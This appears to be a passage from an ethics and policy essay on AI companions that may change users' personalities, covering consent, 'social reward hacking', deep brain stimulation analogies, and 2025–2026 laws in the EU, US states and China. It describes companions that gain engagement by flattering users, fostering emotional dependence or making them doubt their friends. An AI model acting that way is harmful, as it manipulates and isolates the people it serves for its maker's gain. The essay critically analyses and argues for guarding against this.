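Suppose a company finds that extraverted users recruit more of their friends, and designs its companion to make Nora more outgoing. The company knows which trait it wants to change and in what direction, so it could ask her, as PEACH asked Omar. If it doesn't ask, it wrongs her even if she would have said yes, because it has decided for her what kind of person she should become.

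A company is more likely to aim only at keeping people talking, and any change in their personalities would be a by-product. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call one version of this "social reward hacking". Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on its objective in a way that defeats its designers' purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. An AI companion could get longer conversations or better ratings by changing what its user wants.

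For example, if Nora stays online longer when a chatbot's replies make her doubt her friends, training it to maximise conversation length will make such replies more common. She may become less trusting, and so less agreeable, though no engineer wanted that. The company could have foreseen this, and once it has evidence of the effect, it is choosing to keep the same objective. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could not fall in love with something "that never criticises you", so at least one company understood the appeal of constant approval.

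The change may also happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Kirk and colleagues think that social reward hacking may be most worrying in this form, because people can guard against a threat they recognise. Nora can't consent to a specific change that nobody can describe, and it would be harsh to blame the company for failing to disclose what it didn't know. But excusing ignorance gives companies a reason not to find out. A company that measures its users' traits and finds a shift has to disclose or stop it, while a competitor that never measures can keep pleading ignorance. A legal duty to look for such changes would remove that advantage.

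### When an AI changes what its users want

Kirk and colleagues make a broader argument about how developers judge whether an AI serves its users. Developers usually assume that people have goals, that the AI can learn them, and that people's feedback shows how well it has done. This works only if the AI doesn't influence the goals or the feedback, but in a long relationship it influences both.

Suppose Omar wants to see more of his friends. He enjoys his AI companion so much that after six months he would rather stay in, and he gives it five stars. The companion suits what he wants now, but it has failed by the standard of what he wanted six months ago. Kirk and colleagues call for "socioaffective alignment", which means evaluating an AI together with its effects on the user's psychology over time, instead of treating the user's preferences as fixed.

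Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts that an AI's influence creates within a person. The AI may have to choose between what a user wants today and what would be good for them later. The user needs to keep making their own choices while the AI shapes their preferences. The user also has to balance the AI's company against their need for other people. Kirk and colleagues do not object to all influence. They think an AI could help people become more like the person they want to be, by giving them information and sound arguments if they ask for help.

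This is a good argument against treating a satisfied user as proof that a companion is harmless, but it is less helpful for deciding which changes are acceptable. Kirk and colleagues consider a choice autonomous only if it is "authentically our own" and nobody else has brought it about. They concede that legitimate changes in preference are hard to tell from undue influence, and their definition, taken literally, would rule out much of the good influence friends have on each other.

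### Friends, partners and employers

People often change one another's personalities without asking for consent. Conscientiousness rises by 0.28 standard deviations around the time of a first job, yet employers don't ask new staff to consent to becoming more conscientious. No trial has shown an AI companion to have an effect that large on any Big Five trait. If employers, partners and friends don't need a person's consent, it is not obvious why a chatbot should.

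One reply is that a single AI system can push millions of people the same way, while Priya may influence a dozen friends, whose other friends pull them in other directions. This gives regulators a reason to care about effects too small for any single user to notice, but it doesn't explain why Nora herself would have been wronged. If a tiny shift is harmless to her when a friend causes it, it is just as harmless when a million other people shift too. Popular novels and television series also reach millions, and nobody asks their audiences for consent.

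Another reply is that the company has commercial aims. Employers do too, but Omar knows that his boss wants him to be punctual for the firm's sake, and he gets a salary in return. A companion seems to be on Nora's side, while its maker may earn more the longer she stays. The company can also test many versions of the companion on its users and keep whichever holds their attention best, which no friend could do. This seems the best reply, though it is much weaker against a company that charges a flat fee and doesn't train its models to increase engagement.

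Critics of AI companions also say that the influence isn't mutual. If Omar treats a friend badly, the friend can object or leave, whereas a companion has nothing at stake. Xing and colleagues found in simulations that chatbots adapt to their users, but a companion that takes on Nora's manner doesn't change what its maker wants from her. However, parents and teachers also influence children far more than children influence them. We accept this partly because parents and teachers have duties to the children that other people can hold them to.

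The objection therefore shows that an AI company does not need consent for every influence it has. The company should still ask users before deliberately changing a trait, tell them about effects it has discovered, and avoid training its AI on objectives that predictably change people for the company's benefit.

### Approving of the change afterwards

Nora might approve of how she has changed. Doctors and philosophers have argued for two decades about how much such approval counts after deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. In 2004 Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch patient. Stimulation relieved his severe symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up debts without seeing that anything was wrong. With the stimulator off, he could weigh his options but was bedridden. His doctors asked him to decide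 in that state, and he chose to keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital.

His approval while he was manic counted for little, because the stimulation might have produced the approval along with the mania. The same could happen with a companion. If it makes Nora more agreeable, she may be more willing to agree that the change is fine, and if it raises her self-esteem, she will probably like the person she has become.

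The Dutch doctors could turn off the stimulator and ask again, which is impossible with a lasting change in a trait. The nearest substitute would be to ask Nora before she starts which changes she would welcome, then ask again after several months without the companion, once she knows how her scores have moved. If she approves both times, she has little to complain about. But she still would not have consented to a change that nobody had described to her, because consent has to come beforehand and leave her free to refuse.

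Her earlier wishes can't settle the matter alone either. Many teenagers would hate to become as sensible as their parents but are glad at 30 that they did, so letting people's earlier selves veto changes would rule out much of growing up.

The debate on brain stimulation also shows how easily ethicists can discuss an effect before it is well established. In 2006 Schüpbach and colleagues reported that some Parkinson's patients no longer recognised themselves after successful surgery, and many philosophers wrote about such cases. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen later argued that the claim that stimulation changes personality rested on very few empirical studies. The claim that AI companions change personality rests on even fewer. But unlike most patients who choose brain surgery, most companion users have neither a serious illness nor a doctor who can discuss the risks with them.

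### The law in December 2026

No law in the table mentions changes in a user's personality, so the last column gives the closest rule.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Whom the closest rule protects | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since 2 February 2025 | All ages | No manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm |
| New York, AI companion law | In effect since 5 November 2025 | All ages | Regular notices that the companion is not human |
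| New York, unsafe companion features | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | No flattery or simulated relationships |
| California, SB 243 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | All ages | Notice that a chatbot is artificial if users might be misled |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Risk assessments and independent audits |
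| China, Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | All ages | No inducing emotional dependence |

### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

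Suppose an AI companion makes Nora feel guilty whenever she logs off, and over two years she becomes generally more anxious. Making her feel guilty could well count as manipulation. Distorted behaviour is harder to establish, because the ban concerns decisions and a trait affects thousands of them. A lawyer could point to the nights when Nora stayed online against her better judgement, but would find it much harder to identify a decision she made only because she had become slightly more anxious.

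The Act's requirement of significant harm is a further obstacle. The preamble helps Nora, since it recognises harm that accumulates over time and does not require intent by the company. An anxiety disorder would presumably be significant harm. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations in emotional stability probably would not be, and a rise in extraversion may not be harm at all. Nora would also struggle to prove that she had changed, since questionnaires can rarely show a change in one person.

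The ban could therefore apply to a company that secretly sets out to make people anxious or submissive. A company that merely optimises for engagement is a borderline case. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not the objective, but a court would still have to find the techniques deceptive or purposefully manipulative. Slow personality drift from ordinary friendly conversation almost certainly falls outside the ban. A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it is unclear whether loneliness would qualify.

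### American laws mostly protect children

New York's older law covers adults, but only requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The reminder must appear at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours after that, according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). Violations can cost a company up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

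The newer New York law addresses much more directly the ways a chatbot might change a trait. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to children. A chatbot may not flatter a child, claim to have a personal relationship with them, offer "personal opinions", or encourage them to keep secrets or isolate themselves. It also may not use personal information the child revealed in an earlier session. This last rule would prevent what Osler worries about, a chatbot that keeps reminding its user of an old description of themselves.

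The law applies to any generative AI that holds ongoing conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service, so it covers general chatbots as well as companion apps. Companies must check users' ages before offering the banned features, so an adult who refuses the check should get the restricted version too. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories were broad or undefined, so it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A ban on flattery raises that problem, since a chatbot that tells a shy teenager she handled a conversation well may be flattering her or just telling the truth.

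California's SB 243 requires companies to say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). But a company can obey every provision and still change its users' traits, so the right to sue would rarely help users whose personalities had changed.

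Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors. It requires companies to either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies that allow children to use their chatbots must assess risks, including severe psychological harm, before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also turn off its long-term memory by default.

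Twelve states had companion bot laws by September, and their limits on manipulation and emotional dependence mostly covered minors, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). General consumer law may still protect adults. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

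### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's Interim Measures protect adults from more than deception. They ban "excessively catering to users" in ways that make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. According to the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies also may not design services to replace real social contact or to "control users' psychology". The last phrase could plausibly cover deliberate personality change. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

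The Measures do not cover work assistants or question-answering tools unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. This boundary may be hard to enforce, since many people who confide in ChatGPT started by using it for something else. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* also points out that the required safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. Companies must report how many people use a service and for how long, but these figures are a poor substitute for measuring how the service has affected its users.

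Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the laws of New York and California with a draft of the Chinese rules. In Xin's account, American law leaves adults to decide how close to get to an AI and to live with the consequences, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect them.

The American approach depends on users' choices being their own, which Kirk and colleagues doubt when a companion has influenced those choices for months. But the Chinese approach can override choices people have made knowingly. Just Security reports that when the Measures took effect, two of the country's biggest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their customised companions after about ten days' notice. Some users lost companions they had modelled on dead relatives, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted the risk of dependence.

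### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Lawmakers have relied most on disclosure. All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This is worth doing for honesty's sake, but it probably does little to prevent unwanted influence. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, knowing that advice came from an AI did not protect people from its influence. Reminders after two or three hours of continuous use would never reach Nora, who talks to her companion for half an hour a night. A notice about effects on personality might work better, but nobody appears to have tested one, and there is no known effect to disclose yet.

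Companies could also let users set goals, as PEACH did. Nora might ask her companion to help her practise for conversations with colleagues and to tell her if she uses it more than she planned. PEACH gives some evidence that people move towards goals they choose, at least by their own account. It doesn't show that having a goal prevents other changes, and the coaching may have had side effects. Since the companion could also influence her goals, Nora should be able to review them outside her conversations with it.

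Limits on relationship-seeking behaviour have the best evidence, because Kirk's trial tested that behaviour directly by adjusting the models' warmth. Warm models made people more attached but no better off emotionally, so a limit would probably do the average user little harm. However, attachment was highest at moderate warmth, so a rule that targeted only the most effusive companions could leave the most habit-forming ones on the market. The trial covered only adults and did not measure personality traits, so it can't show whether New York's ban will protect teenagers' personalities.

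The case for restricting memory is weaker. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, how close people felt to an AI depended more on repeated use than on the information it had about them. Companies should also introduce any limit gradually, because people who already have a companion may grieve if it suddenly stops responding warmly or disappears.

Independent audits could check whether companies do what they promise. Auditors can test a chatbot for flattery without involving any users, but they can't tell from its replies whether it changes people's traits. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources on companion-style AI and proposed safety measures for it, which they describe as an agenda for evaluation, not a validated standard. The strongest evidence they found was for short-term symptom relief from therapeutic chatbots,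 and we can infer little from it about the effects of using a companion for years.

An audit for personality change would have to follow consenting users over time, which California's lawmakers have not asked for. Adam's Law requires companies to assess physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination, but such an assessment could miss a gradual change in a child's personality.
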